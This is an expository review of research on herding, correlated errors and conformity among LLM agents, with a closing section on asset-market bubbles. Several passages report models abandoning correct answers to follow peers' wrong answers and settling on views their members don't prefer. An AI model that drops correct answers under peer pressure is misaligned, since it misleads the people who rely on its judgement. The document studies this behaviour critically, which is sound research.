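Song rankings in the Music Lab worlds mostly corrected themselves over time. Van de Rijt split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and compared the song ranking in each half with the ranking in the independent group. The correlation was higher in the later half in 15 of the 16 worlds. With the random grid, the average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.78, almost the 0.79 expected from a sample of independent choices of the same size. With the ordered list, it rose from 0.57 to 0.66, compared with 0.75 expected from independent choices, so the correction was incomplete when the experiment ended.

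A later experiment by Salganik and Watts, which van de Rijt reanalyzed, was a harsher test. Partway through, the researchers secretly reversed the chart in two worlds, so that the most popular song appeared last with the lowest count and the least popular appeared first with the highest. Among the later visitors, the best song again got more downloads than the worst, by 75 to 74 in one world and 99 to 58 in the other.

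However, better songs can become more popular without making the chart predictable. Krumme and colleagues simulated the ordered list for 100,000 listens instead of about 2,500. Downloads rose from 39 to 51 per 100 listens, so the simulated visitors more often found songs they liked. But the differences between worlds shrank by only about a third.

### The same experiment with 168,480 agents

Hashemi and colleagues replaced the visitors with LLM agents built on 13 models. Five of these were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The researchers used a music generator to make 48 new songs, so no model could have learned about them in training. The agents saw only the titles and lyrics.

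Each agent received an age, a gender, a country and two favorite genres. It chose four of the 48 titles, read the lyrics and decided whether to recommend each song. Every recommendation raised that song's count before the next agent's turn.

Each model had 17 worlds:

- one independent world of 1,440 agents, without counts
- eight "weak influence" worlds of 720 agents, with counts beside the titles but the titles in random order
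- eight "strong influence" worlds of 720 agents, with the titles ordered by count.

That makes 12,960 agents per model. Hashemi and colleagues used two main measures, and applied both to the original Music Lab data as a human benchmark. One is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of shares lies from another. If *p*(*i*) is song *i*'s share of the recommendations in a world with counts, and *q*(*i*) is its share in the independent world, then

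D = Σᵢ p(i) × log( p(i) / q(i) )

The sum covers all 48 songs. The researchers first add half a recommendation to each song's count so that no share is zero. D is zero when the two charts match.

The other measure, unpredictability, compares the eight worlds with one another instead of with the independent world. For each song, it is the average difference in share across the 28 possible pairs of worlds. The overall figure is the average over all the songs:

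U = (1/48) × Σᵢ (1/28) × Σ_{j<k} | pⱼ(i) − pₖ(i) |

An example with only two songs that are equally popular in the independent world shows why both measures are useful. If song A gets 90% of the recommendations in all eight worlds, D is 0.37 in each and U is zero, because the counts changed the result the same way each time. If A gets 90% in four worlds and 10% in the other four, D is still 0.37, but U is 0.46, because luck decided which song won in each world.

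### How strongly the agents followed the counts

Popularity counts pulled every model away from its independent choices. On average, the models diverged about nine times as far as humans did under weak influence and four times as far under strong influence. The models without reasoning diverged 2.4 times as far as the reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. Under strong influence, GPT-5's divergence was close to that of humans, while Gemma 3 4B, a small model, diverged more than eight times as far.

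The ninefold figure probably exaggerates the difference in herding. Even without counts, the agents' recommendations were much more concentrated on a few songs than people's downloads were, so many songs had a tiny independent share. A song that rises to 10% adds 0.16 to D if its independent share was 2%, but 0.46 if it was 0.1%. The same final chart can therefore produce a larger divergence in an AI population.

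Unpredictability does not depend on the independent shares in this way, and its gap is smaller. Multiplying U by 24 gives the share of recommendations that would have to move to other songs for two worlds' charts to match. For the AI agents without counts, this was only about 7%. The table gives the results under strong influence, with two correlations that show what best predicted a song's popularity.

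| Population | Recommendations that would have to move | Correlation with independent choices | Correlation between first 30 agents and later ones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People (downloads) | 30% | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models | 37% | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Models without reasoning | 70% | 0.34 | 0.93 |

The reasoning models were only slightly less predictable than people, and their charts stayed closer to their independent choices. Three of the five (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) were slightly more predictable than people under strong influence, but all 13 models were less predictable than people under weak influence.

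The models without reasoning mostly repeated whatever the first few agents recommended. Gemma 3 4B was the most extreme case. Its first 30 agents' recommendations had a correlation of 0.998 with those of all later agents, while the model's independent choices had a correlation of only 0.12 with the popularity of songs in those worlds. The comparison with people is less exact in the last column because 30 visitors made only about 40 downloads, whereas 30 agents could make up to 120 recommendations. The early human choices were therefore probably a noisier sample.

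More capable models were less susceptible. Hashemi and colleagues ranked the models by a general index of ability, on which they scored from 1 to 48. The rank correlation between ability and divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though the second narrowly missed statistical significance. The correlation between ability and unpredictability relative to the independent world was about −0.7 under both. These results suggest that stronger models may do better at this task, and none of the 13 models tested was among the strongest available when the results appeared in October 2026. However, the sample is small and the models also differ in size and training, so the results do not prove that ability itself protects against herding.

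### Did the AI worlds recover?

Hashemi and colleagues applied van de Rijt's comparison of earlier and later choices to the AI worlds. Some worlds moved towards the model's independent ranking and others moved away from it. Under strong influence, the average change was close to zero.

An average near zero can arise in two ways. GPT-5's charts already had a correlation of 0.82 with its independent choices, so there was little to correct, while Gemma 3 4B had a lot to correct and didn't. Calculating a ceiling for each model, as van de Rijt did for people, would help separate these cases. The result also doesn't show whether a lead is permanent or would fade very slowly, and Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that longer runs might have corrected themselves.

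The basic pattern persisted after two changes to the set-up. Lowering the temperature setting, which makes the models' output less random, did not reduce herding. Letting each agent read 12 songs instead of four cut the average divergence from 1.19 to 0.75, which fits the idea that limited attention helps early leads grow. But the share of recommendations that would have to move fell only from 57% to 48%.

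### What a music chart can reveal about mistakes

Taste has no right answer, so an agent that follows the count is not necessarily making an error. The prompt asked the agents which songs they would recommend to others, and other agents' recommendations are reasonable evidence about that. In Krumme and colleagues' simulation, the counts helped people find songs they liked. Hiding the counts would break the feedback loop but also remove this help.

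The differences between worlds are better evidence of spurious consensus than the divergence from independent choices is. If a model picks one set of favorites in one world and a quite different set in another, the songs themselves can't explain the strength of the agreement in both.

The gap between people and agents is less certain because their tasks differed. People heard the music, decided how many songs to try and downloaded the ones they wanted, while agents read lyrics, always chose four songs and made recommendations. Hashemi and colleagues therefore treat the human results as a rough benchmark and note that a fair comparison would need people to do exactly what the agents did.

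People favored the top of the list even when its order was random, while most of the models had little or no such tendency. Part of the effect of an ordered list on people therefore came from position alone, which may make them look more influenced by counts than they were.

Each AI population also consisted of a single model with different personas. Some people in a crowd pay little attention to popularity, and their choices keep adding independent evidence to the count. Copies of one model may all respond to the count similarly. A population of different models might therefore correct itself more often, but the experiment did not include one.

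It is also unclear whether the counts changed how the agents judged songs or only which ones they chose to read. Hashemi and colleagues say that both happened, but their main measures combine the two effects. Showing the counts only when agents choose, or only when they judge, would separate the effects and show whether agents resemble the Music Lab visitors, who ignored popularity once they had heard a song.

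### Why the trading agents ignored the crowd

The agents in Hansen and Lee's markets almost never herded unless a note in the prompt recommended it. This is most likely because each agent had a strong private signal and usually valued the asset from that signal alone.

An agent choosing four songs from 48 titles has nothing comparable, because it hasn't read the lyrics yet and the only number beside each title is the count. Zhu and colleagues, whom Hashemi and colleagues cite, similarly found that models conformed more to other agents' answers when they were less certain of their own.

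The form of the social information probably matters too, because an agent can follow a count of recommendations without working out anyone's private signal. The moving price is a less likely explanation, since Hansen and Lee's agents still followed their own signals when the price was fixed.

The two experiments also define herding differently. Hansen and Lee recorded it only when an agent would make the same trade whatever its signal. They would not count an agent that gave earlier trades a little weight, but not enough to change its decision. In the song worlds, even a slight influence from earlier choices can grow. An average title has about an 8.3% chance of being among an agent's four choices. If a small early lead raises that to 12%, the song gets about 44% more readers, and some of them will raise its count again.

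This is conjecture, because the experiments used different models and also differed in several other ways. One test could give each song agent a private tip, such as a list of four songs from a reviewer who shares its taste and is right 70% of the time. If the agents then ignored the counts, the private signal would be the likely explanation. The reverse test would withhold the signal from some of the trading agents to see whether they began to follow the trades.

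### Predicting how a post spreads through a network

Every agent in the song worlds saw the same kind of chart, but an agent on a social network sees only what its own contacts have done, and some agents have many more contacts than others. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) studied how posts spread under these conditions.

One study simulated networks of 1,000 agents, all running Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model. Each agent acted as a social media user who wants to maximize engagement. A few randomly chosen agents began by sharing a political post. The others learned how many of the accounts they followed supported it, for example 2 out of 10, and decided whether to share it too. An agent that declined could reconsider each time another account it followed shared the post.

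To predict the outcome, Baumann and Starnini first questioned single agents outside the network. They estimated *f*(*m*, *k*), the probability that an agent with *k* contacts shares the post when *m* of them have done so. This took 200 queries for every combination of *m* and *k*, or about two million for each post. Because an agent decides again after each new share, the probability that it has shared by the time *m* contacts have done so is

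F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)]

Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of sharing a post when one contact has shared it, 20% when a second has and 40% when a third has. The chance that the agent has shared the post after the third is 57%. Repeated exposure can therefore spread a post even if agents usually decline to share it.

The measurements showed that an agent's decision to share a post depended on how many contacts it had and what the post said, as well as on the percentage of contacts who had shared it. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared a post, an agent almost never shared it. When 20 of 100 had, the probability was between 20% and 94%, depending on the post. The content mattered most for agents with few contacts. When one of three contacts had shared a post, an agent shared it 82% of the time if it supported gun rights, but at most 23% of the time if it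 was any of the other three posts.

Simulations that drew decisions from these probabilities closely reproduced the full cascades, including the number of initial sharers at which a post suddenly spread to most of the network. Two posts spread slightly earlier among the real agents than the simulations predicted.

The predictions failed when Baumann and Starnini averaged the probabilities over agents with different numbers of contacts. On a network with a few highly connected agents, the averaged version predicted that almost any initial group would set off a large cascade, but in the full simulations, between 6% and 15% of agents had to start sharing before a post reached half the network. On a sparse network, the averaged version failed to predict a large cascade of the gun-rights post that only about 2% of agents were needed to start.

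These errors grow as agents' numbers of contacts become more unequal, and their direction can depend on the post, so no single correction for the shape of the network will remove them. A useful forecast requires measurements for each post and for agents with different numbers of contacts.

The evidence comes from one small model, one prompt and four posts, and the agents had no memory of earlier decisions. The instruction to maximize engagement may have encouraged them to share whatever was already popular. The agents had no private evidence about the posts, so the cascades show how sharing spreads but are weak evidence of whether agents would come to believe something false.

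The same approach could help answer the open question about the song worlds. Researchers could measure how likely an agent is to recommend a song at different levels of popularity, then check van de Rijt's condition directly instead of running a world for hundreds of thousands of turns. But each agent sees 48 counts at once, and there are too many combinations to measure one by one, so researchers would first have to find out which features of the chart the agents respond to.

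## Why agreement in AI discussions and votes can be weak evidence

When ten agents vote for the same answer, the total doesn't show how many of them got it from the same source, so their votes may be worth less than ten independent pieces of evidence. Treating opinions that share a source as independent evidence is called correlation neglect. Agents can make this mistake about one another during a discussion, and so can a person who reads the final vote.

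### One tip, counted many times

Eyster and Rabin (2010), in *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, worked out how much this mistake can mislead a group. The agents in their model act in turn, and each assumes that everyone before it relied only on private evidence.

Suppose agent A has a tip that is right 70% of the time, and nobody else has any evidence. A announces a 70% chance that the answer is yes. B repeats 70%. C mistakes these for two independent tips and arrives at 84%. D hears 70%, 70% and 84%, multiplies the odds and announces 97%. E does the same and announces 99.9%. The evidence that each agent thinks it has keeps doubling, so confidence rises toward 100%, but the group still has only one tip and should be at 70%.

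The problem remains even if every agent gets its own tip. The eighth agent counts A's tip 64 times and its own tip once. If all the tips are equally strong, the later tips can never outweigh A's, because even if they all point the other way, they only balance it. The group therefore almost always becomes nearly certain of whatever A's tip suggested, and is wrong 30% of the time.

The farmers in the cascade model saw only whether their neighbors planted, so they sensibly stopped at 71% confidence. Eyster and Rabin's agents can see exactly how confident the others are. A careful agent could work out every earlier tip from those confidence levels, and a long line of careful agents would almost never be wrong.

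People make a similar mistake in the laboratory. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, asked participants to estimate a number from several reports. In one condition the reports were independent. In the other, one source reported its signal directly, and each of the other reports averaged that signal with a new one. Suppose the direct report is 12 and the three averaged reports are all 8. The underlying signals must then be 12, 4, 4 and 4, which average 6, but someone who averages the reports gets 9.

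Many participants neglected the overlap, although some handled it correctly. Most had the mathematical skill to account for it, and drawing their attention to the underlying signals had a large effect. The main difficulty was noticing the problem, which is even harder in a discussion where nobody mentions their sources.

### How many opinions a group is worth

A standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough correction. If *n* opinions are equally reliable and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, they are worth

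effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent opinions. The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging *n* independent estimates divides the variance by *n*, but correlated errors only partly cancel, so the variance falls by this smaller factor.

Ten agents with a correlation of 0.5 count as 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8, independent agents. A thousand count as just under 2, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation.

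Agreement is weaker evidence when agents' errors are correlated. Matching answers alone don't show this correlation, because agents that are each right 95% of the time will agree on most questions even if their mistakes are unrelated.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine equally accurate independent judges would almost never agree on a wrong label.

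Human annotators had effective numbers of 4.0 to 5.8 across this and two similar tasks, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. The comparison may overstate the human advantage, because many of the sentences were ambiguous and people's votes also defined the right answer.

### Different models, same mistakes

The overlap also appears on other tasks. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on a leaderboard of four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

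Some of this agreement arises because certain wrong options are more tempting than others, not necessarily because the models learned from the same text. Shared errors make a vote less reliable in either case. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions.

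Mixing model families helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that check the same claims. If the two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, they both accept a false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

With error rates of 20% and a correlation of 0.36, this is 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces it to 8.2%, while lowering both error rates to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. Pairing models from different families did lower the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 in one of the paper's tests, but joint acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second method it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. (Both methods used probes, which are simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity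 whether a claim is true.)

The most extreme figure comes from finance, where Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, asked Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek separately each day about 24 large US-listed stocks. When all three made a call on the same stock in a calm market, they unanimously recommended buying 97% of the time. The correctness of their calls had a correlation of 0.96 between models, so the three together gave only as much evidence as 1.03 independent models.

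This exaggerates how alike the models are. If two models both recommend buying, they must be right or wrong together, whatever their reasons. Zhang also left out every case in which a model recommended holding, which is an obvious way to disagree with a "buy". Over a quarter of DeepSeek's calls were to sell, so the cases in which all three models made a call may not be typical. Still, a customer who saw "buy" recommendations from three companies would have had little more evidence than a customer who saw only one.

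### What the effective number leaves out

The formula uses only pairs, and pairs can't fully describe a group. If three judges are each wrong half the time and no two are correlated, the formula gives an effective number of three, but the majority could be right 75% of the time or only 25%. In one version, four cases are equally likely: all three judges are wrong, or only the first, only the second, or only the third is wrong. The majority is then right 75% of the time. In the opposite version, the four equally likely cases are that all three are right or that only the first, second, or third is right, so the majority is right 25% of the time.

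Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a gap of this kind among 67 language models available in mid-2026. All of them failed on the same 17 of 330 math problems (5.2%), about two and a half times as many as a standard statistical model predicted from their pairwise correlations. The size of the gap is uncertain because it rests on only 17 problems. But unanimous mistakes, which are the hardest to notice, may be more common than the effective number implies.

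### Copies of one model

A simpler way to form a group is to ask one model the same question repeatedly. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed runs that drew 50 answers per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family. On graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer in those cases was wrong 48% of the time. Answers from a smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, agreed with one another less but were about as accurate. GPT-4.1 is an old model and newer ones would score higher, but repeated sampling can't remove an error that a model makes every time.

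Discussion can make copies of a model even more alike. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) let up to 30 copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, see one another's answers and revise their own twice. On hard arithmetic problems, 30 debating copies gave the equivalent of about 1.8 distinct answers, compared with about 6 for copies that only reconsidered their own answers. On multiple-choice questions, the copies agreed so closely from the start that debate had little diversity to remove.

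These figures measure the variety of answers, so they aren't directly comparable with Kohli's 2.2 effective judges. Thirty copies that all found the right answer would also count as one. When Bertalanič and Fortuna measured whether the copies were right or wrong together, they found that adding copies brought little new information on the arithmetic problems, even without debate.

### What agents do when they see other answers

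An agent that changes its answer after seeing its peers' answers might be correcting itself or giving in. *Herd Behavior* (Cho, Guntuku and Ungar, 2025) measured how often GPT-4o-mini changed its answer to multiple-choice questions after seeing one peer's answer. The agent changed 48% of its answers when the peer gave the answer it considered second most likely, and 29% when the peer gave the answer it considered least likely. When the peer agreed with it, the agent changed 3%.

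Cho and colleagues call these likelihoods the agent's "perceived confidence" in its peer, but the peer never stated how confident it was. The agent was easier to persuade of answers it already found plausible, which is reasonable. It was also easier to persuade when the peer was an expert in the subject. On the graduate-level science questions, it changed 72% of its answers in that case and 46% when the peer's expertise was in another field.

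Agents also changed more answers on factual questions when peers gave reasons (30%) than when the agents saw only names or totals (21% to 22%), and more when they read the disagreeing peers first. But when peers gave reasons, the number of peers on each side hardly affected whether an agent switched. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), eight models conformed to a stated norm 80% to 88% of the time, whether a few people had mentioned it casually or an executive had ordered it. Agents that respond so little to the number or authority of their sources are unlikely to check whether those sources are independent.

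Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, tested how peers' answers can mislead or correct a model. Four small open-weight models answered 2,500 questions, saw the answers of six simulated peers without any reasons, and answered again. In the baseline condition, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one.

In one paper, the share of right answers that models abandoned rose from 15.6% to 62.9% when all six peers gave the same wrong answer. The share of wrong answers that models corrected rose less, from 32.7% to 51.5%, when all six peers were right.

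But this baseline already favors the right answer by three votes to one. Moving to six wrong answers reverses that lead, so it should have a larger effect on anyone who counts votes than moving to six right answers, which only strengthens it. Comparing the final rates is fairer.

| Model | Right answers abandoned when all peers were wrong | Wrong answers corrected when all peers were right |
| --- | --- | --- |
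| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.5% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.6% | 59.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 61.3% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 18.4% | 5.0% |
| All four | 62.9% | 51.5% |

Three of the four models were still easier to mislead than to correct, but the overall gap is 11 points rather than the 28-point difference between the two increases. Qwen followed unanimous peers almost every time, whether they were right or wrong. As Qu and colleagues point out, the questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder, which would also make corrections rarer.

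Switching isn't necessarily a mistake either, because six independent peers as accurate as the agent should usually outweigh its own answer. But if the peers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the six count as only 1.7 independent peers, and the prompt gave the models no way to tell whether errors were correlated.

Agents may follow others even when they have good evidence of their own. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) studied single handoffs from one agent to the next and found that the second agent moved towards the first's specific wrong answer despite having enough evidence to correct it.

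### Groups that hold on to a view their members don't prefer

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) examined this kind of influence in whole groups. In the main simulations, 50 copies of a model each supported one of two opinions. At every step, one randomly chosen agent saw all the others' current opinions and stated its own, with no memory of earlier steps. The researchers tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions.

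One curve fitted almost all the results. If *m* is the first opinion's lead, from −1 when nobody supports it to +1 when everybody does, an agent chooses it with probability

P = ½ × (1 + tanh(β × (m + h)))

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to +1, β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and *h* is the model's own leaning. With β = 2 and a slight leaning toward the first opinion (*h* = 0.1), an agent in an evenly split group chooses that opinion 60% of the time, and it soon takes over. But if 90% of the group starts out supporting the second opinion, an agent chooses the first only 6% of the time, and the group settles at about 96% support for the second, despite its members' leaning toward the first. A stronger leaning of *h* = 0.5 would be enough to return the group to the first opinion.

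More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in the range where Gemma 3 27B could get stuck like this, compared with about 60% for the Gemini model and 30% for the ChatGPT model. The researchers checked the prediction with simulations in which 95% of agents started on the side the model didn't favor, and the formula correctly predicted which groups would stay there and which would recover. For example, Gemma groups always returned to preferring renewable energy to fossil fuels.

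Most of the opinion pairs had no right answer, and the agents gave one another no reasons. The results show that near-unanimous agreement can persist on a view that no agent would have chosen in an evenly divided group. The experimenters imposed the initial majority, so the experiment doesn't measure how often such a majority would arise by itself.

### The 99.9% agreement claim

The chains of loan-assessing agents in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* would be a more extreme case. The paper reports 99.9% agreement and almost no error correction for large models, compared with roughly 90% agreement and roughly 20% error correction for a small model.

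The researchers combined a few values of income, credit score and other attributes into 5,760 artificial applications. Four copies of one model, playing a consumer advocate, a data scientist, a regulator and a risk manager, took turns judging each application, and each could read all the earlier assessments. The researchers tried all 24 orders of the roles with two Llama models and eight orders with Qwen 2.5 72B.

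The source of the two headline figures is much less clear. The paper has no table of them and doesn't define error correction. Identifying an error also requires a correct decision to compare with, and the paper mentions risk labels from a scoring function but doesn't give the function.

The agreement figure is also hard to reconcile with the paper's other results. The first agent in a chain sees only the application, so if the later agents nearly always agree with it, the chain's approval rate must be almost the same as that agent's rate when working alone. Llama 3.1 70B's chains approved between 71.5% and 93.2% of applications, depending on the order, so the four roles' separate approval rates should span about 22 points. But the paper describes those rates as "much closer together", without giving the numbers. Either that description is wrong or the 99.9% measures something else.

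The researchers also had the four roles assess the same applications independently, and a judge then combined their decisions. The paper doesn't report how much those independent decisions agreed, which would show how much of the 99.9% came from reading earlier assessments. The effect of order is better documented and suggests that early assessments matter, although here too the main text and the appendix give different ranges.

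The claim that hedges such as "slightly elevated but acceptable" raised denials by 23% has even less support. The appendix describes one neutral template for all the applications, but no experiment that changed the wording of an agent's message. If the researchers only compared messages that had hedges with messages that didn't, the hedged ones may have been about riskier applicants.

The 23% figure is also ambiguous. If 17% of applications would otherwise fail, it could mean a rise to 21% (a relative increase) or to 40% (an increase in percentage points). A reader who treats "slightly elevated" as a mild warning also may not have misread it. A proper test would take one application and one earlier assessment, change only the hedge, and give both versions to the next agent many times. Until someone runs that test, the 23% is best treated as an anecdote.

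### Telling the causes of agreement apart

Agents may agree because they all reasoned correctly, because they share an error, or because some deferred to others. A final vote looks the same in all three cases, but the agents' separate answers can distinguish them.

| Cause of agreement | Answers before contact | Effect of seeing peers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared correct reasoning | Mostly the same and right | Little change |
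| Shared error | Mostly the same and wrong | Little change |
| Deference | Often different | Agents move towards their peers, even if an experimenter invented the peers' answers |

Comparing answers before and after a discussion doesn't quite show how much agents influenced one another, because agents also change their answers when nobody influences them. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this with five copies of GPT-4o in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. On 1,040 questions where the copies disagreed, each copy answered again under three separate conditions, in which it reconsidered alone, saw its peers' answers, or saw their answers and reasoning.

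Working alone, the copies changed 37% of their answers. Of the answers they kept, 29% changed to a peer's answer when the copy could see its peers' choices. This 29% measures peer influence much better than the raw 47% of answers that changed after a copy saw its peers' choices, but it doesn't show whether following the peers was a mistake. Of the 960 changes, 349 corrected an error, 295 introduced one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

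Hao and colleagues found that when at least one peer was right, corrections were more likely than new errors, by about 9 points after adjusting for how many peers supported the agent's original answer. This seems to conflict with Qu and colleagues' finding that models are easier to mislead than to correct. The experiments used different models and different mixtures of peer answers, so neither result is likely to hold everywhere. In both, the available answers strongly influenced the agents. In a further test by Hao and colleagues, accuracy was 6% when none of four peers was right, 14% with one right, 61% with two and 89% with three.

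All of these comparisons need an answer key. When there isn't one, Gorbett and colleagues suggest asking models about opposites, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models each accept both statements, they must share an error. This check can prove that shared errors exist but can't rule them out, because two models that accept only the false statement pass it just as two correct models do. In the paper's tests on model outputs, the check caught between 30% and 78% of shared errors, depending on the dataset, after the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes.

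### The best evidence that discussion helps

The best-controlled evidence that discussion helps is for individual agents. On the questions where Hao and colleagues' copies disagreed, accuracy rose from 36.9% to 42.2% when they reconsidered alone, and to 45.9% when they read their peers' reasoning. Reading that reasoning therefore added 3.7 percentage points beyond reconsidering alone.

The group's decision didn't improve, though. Across all 4,900 questions, the majority vote was right 77.35% of the time whether agents read their peers' reasoning or reconsidered alone. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading the peers' reasoning corrected 107 group answers, made 107 others wrong, and used 57% more text. Bertalanič and Fortuna reached a similar conclusion with a placebo, in which agents saw answers to unrelated questions. On the hard arithmetic problems, the placebo worked about as well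 as reconsidering alone, and real debate did no better.

Cho and colleagues provide the best evidence of a benefit to the group. Five copies of GPT-4o-mini answered 500 difficult questions, and the researchers counted a group as right only if all five gave the correct answer. Dividing the share of groups that were right by the share that were unanimous shows how often a unanimous answer was correct, and so how far an observer could trust one.

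| Condition | Unanimous | Unanimous and right | Right when unanimous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alone, answer only | 13% | 4% | 31% |
| Alone, with step-by-step reasoning | 28% | 23% | 82% |
| After seeing peers, least persuasive format | 69% | 16% | 23% |
| After seeing peers, most persuasive format | 54% | 29% | 54% |

The most persuasive format, which included the peers' reasons, produced more correct unanimous answers than step-by-step reasoning alone. This is a gain by the paper's measure, although a majority vote might have given a different ranking. The format also produced many more wrong unanimous answers, so unanimity after the discussion was much weaker evidence than unanimity among agents that had worked separately.

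These experiments may understate what discussion can do, because every agent saw the same question and none had private facts to share. The agents in Galanis's markets had such facts but mostly did not share them.

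## Price bubbles in human and AI markets

A bubble can form even when nobody has private information. Some buyers assume that a recent rise will continue, while others know the asset is overpriced but expect to resell it for even more.

### How a price can leave a known value

Suppose a share pays an average dividend of 3 per period indefinitely, and a bank account pays 5% interest per period. It takes 60 in the bank to earn 3, so the share is worth 60. Someone who pays 80 for it earns only 3.75% from the dividend. But if they can sell the share for 81 next period, they earn 4 in all, or 5%. The next buyer has to resell at 82.05 to earn 5% too. Economists call this a rational bubble, because nobody loses by taking part as long as another buyer turns up.

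A rational bubble grows slowly because the gap between the price and 60 widens by only 5% per period. Starting from 80, the price would take 51 periods to reach 300.

Extrapolation can push the price up much faster. In the market that Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, borrowed from an earlier human experiment, six participants forecast the price of a share like this one. A computer then sets the price at which the share's expected return matches the bank's:

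price = (average forecast for the next period + 3) / 1.05

If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60. Suppose instead that the last two prices were 60 and 66. The forecasters don't know the current price yet, so they have to forecast two periods past the last price they know. If they all expect the price to keep rising by 6 per period, they forecast 78, and the formula gives a current price of 77. The latest rise is now 11 instead of 6. If they keep extrapolating this way, the next two prices are 98 and 135. They had forecast 78 for the period in which the price reached 98, so to them it would seem that they should have extrapolated more.

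Neither kind of buyer needs a false belief about hidden knowledge, so a bubble is only indirect evidence of a mirage. It shows that traders act on rising prices, but not that they mistake the rises for signs of new information. Bubbles and mirages can occur in the same market, and Oechssler and colleagues saw more bubbles when one trader might have had inside information.

### The standard experiment

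Smith, Suchanek and Williams introduced the best-known laboratory test in *Bubbles, Crashes, and Endogenous Expectations in Experimental Spot Asset Markets* (1988). In its most familiar version, people trade shares in a double auction for 15 periods. At the end of each period, every share pays a dividend of 0, 8, 28 or 60 cents, all equally likely, for an average of 24 cents. The shares are worthless after the last dividend. The fundamental value is therefore 24 cents times the number of dividends remaining, so it starts at 360 cents and falls by 24 cents each period, to 24 cents in the last period.

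*Asset Price Bubbles and Crashes with Near-Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Duffy and Ünver, 2004) reviews this experiment and those that followed. The experimenters displayed the current fundamental value on traders' screens, so traders didn't have to calculate it. Participants started with different mixes of cash and shares with the same total value. In one version, some had three shares and $2.25 and others had one share and $9.45, both worth $13.05 at $3.60 a share. Traders who cared only about their average earnings had nothing to gain by trading at the fundamental value.

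First-time participants traded a lot anyway. The price usually began below the fundamental value, climbed well above it and stayed there for several periods while the fundamental value kept falling. It then crashed near the end, to about the fundamental value or lower. Bubbles tended to disappear once participants had gained experience of the same market. But Kopányi-Peuker and Weber found in a 2021 experiment, cited in *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025), that experience does not reliably eliminate bubbles.

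Traders' hopes of reselling at a higher price don't fully explain these bubbles. When Lei and colleagues prevented traders from speculating and gave them a second market to trade in, bubbles became unlikely but still sometimes formed, according to Duffy and Ünver. Some participants may not have understood that the asset's value falls. In 2012, Kirchler, Huber and Stöckl, whom Lopez-Lira also cites, identified confusion about the fundamental value as a key cause.

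### Measuring a bubble

Duffy and Ünver complain that experimenters mostly identified bubbles by eye. Two measures that Stöckl, Huber and Kirchler proposed in 2010 are now common:

relative deviation = (1/N) × Σₜ (Pₜ − Vₜ) / V̄

relative absolute deviation = (1/N) × Σₜ |Pₜ − Vₜ| / V̄

*N* is the number of periods, Pₜ is the average price in period *t*, Vₜ is the fundamental value in that period, and V̄ is the average fundamental value over all periods. In the 15-period experiment, V̄ is 192. Because the formulas divide by this average, an error of 24 cents counts equally in every period. If they divided by each period's own value instead, the same error would count as 7% in the first period and 100% in the last.

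Relative deviation measures whether the asset was too expensive or too cheap on average, while relative absolute deviation measures how far the price was from the value in either direction. Suppose traders ignore the falling value and the price stays at 200 throughout. The asset is then too cheap for seven periods and too expensive for eight. These errors nearly cancel, so the relative deviation is only 4%, but the relative absolute deviation is 47%. By the end, the value has fallen so far that the unchanged price is more than eight times the value.

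### Bubbles among nearly random traders

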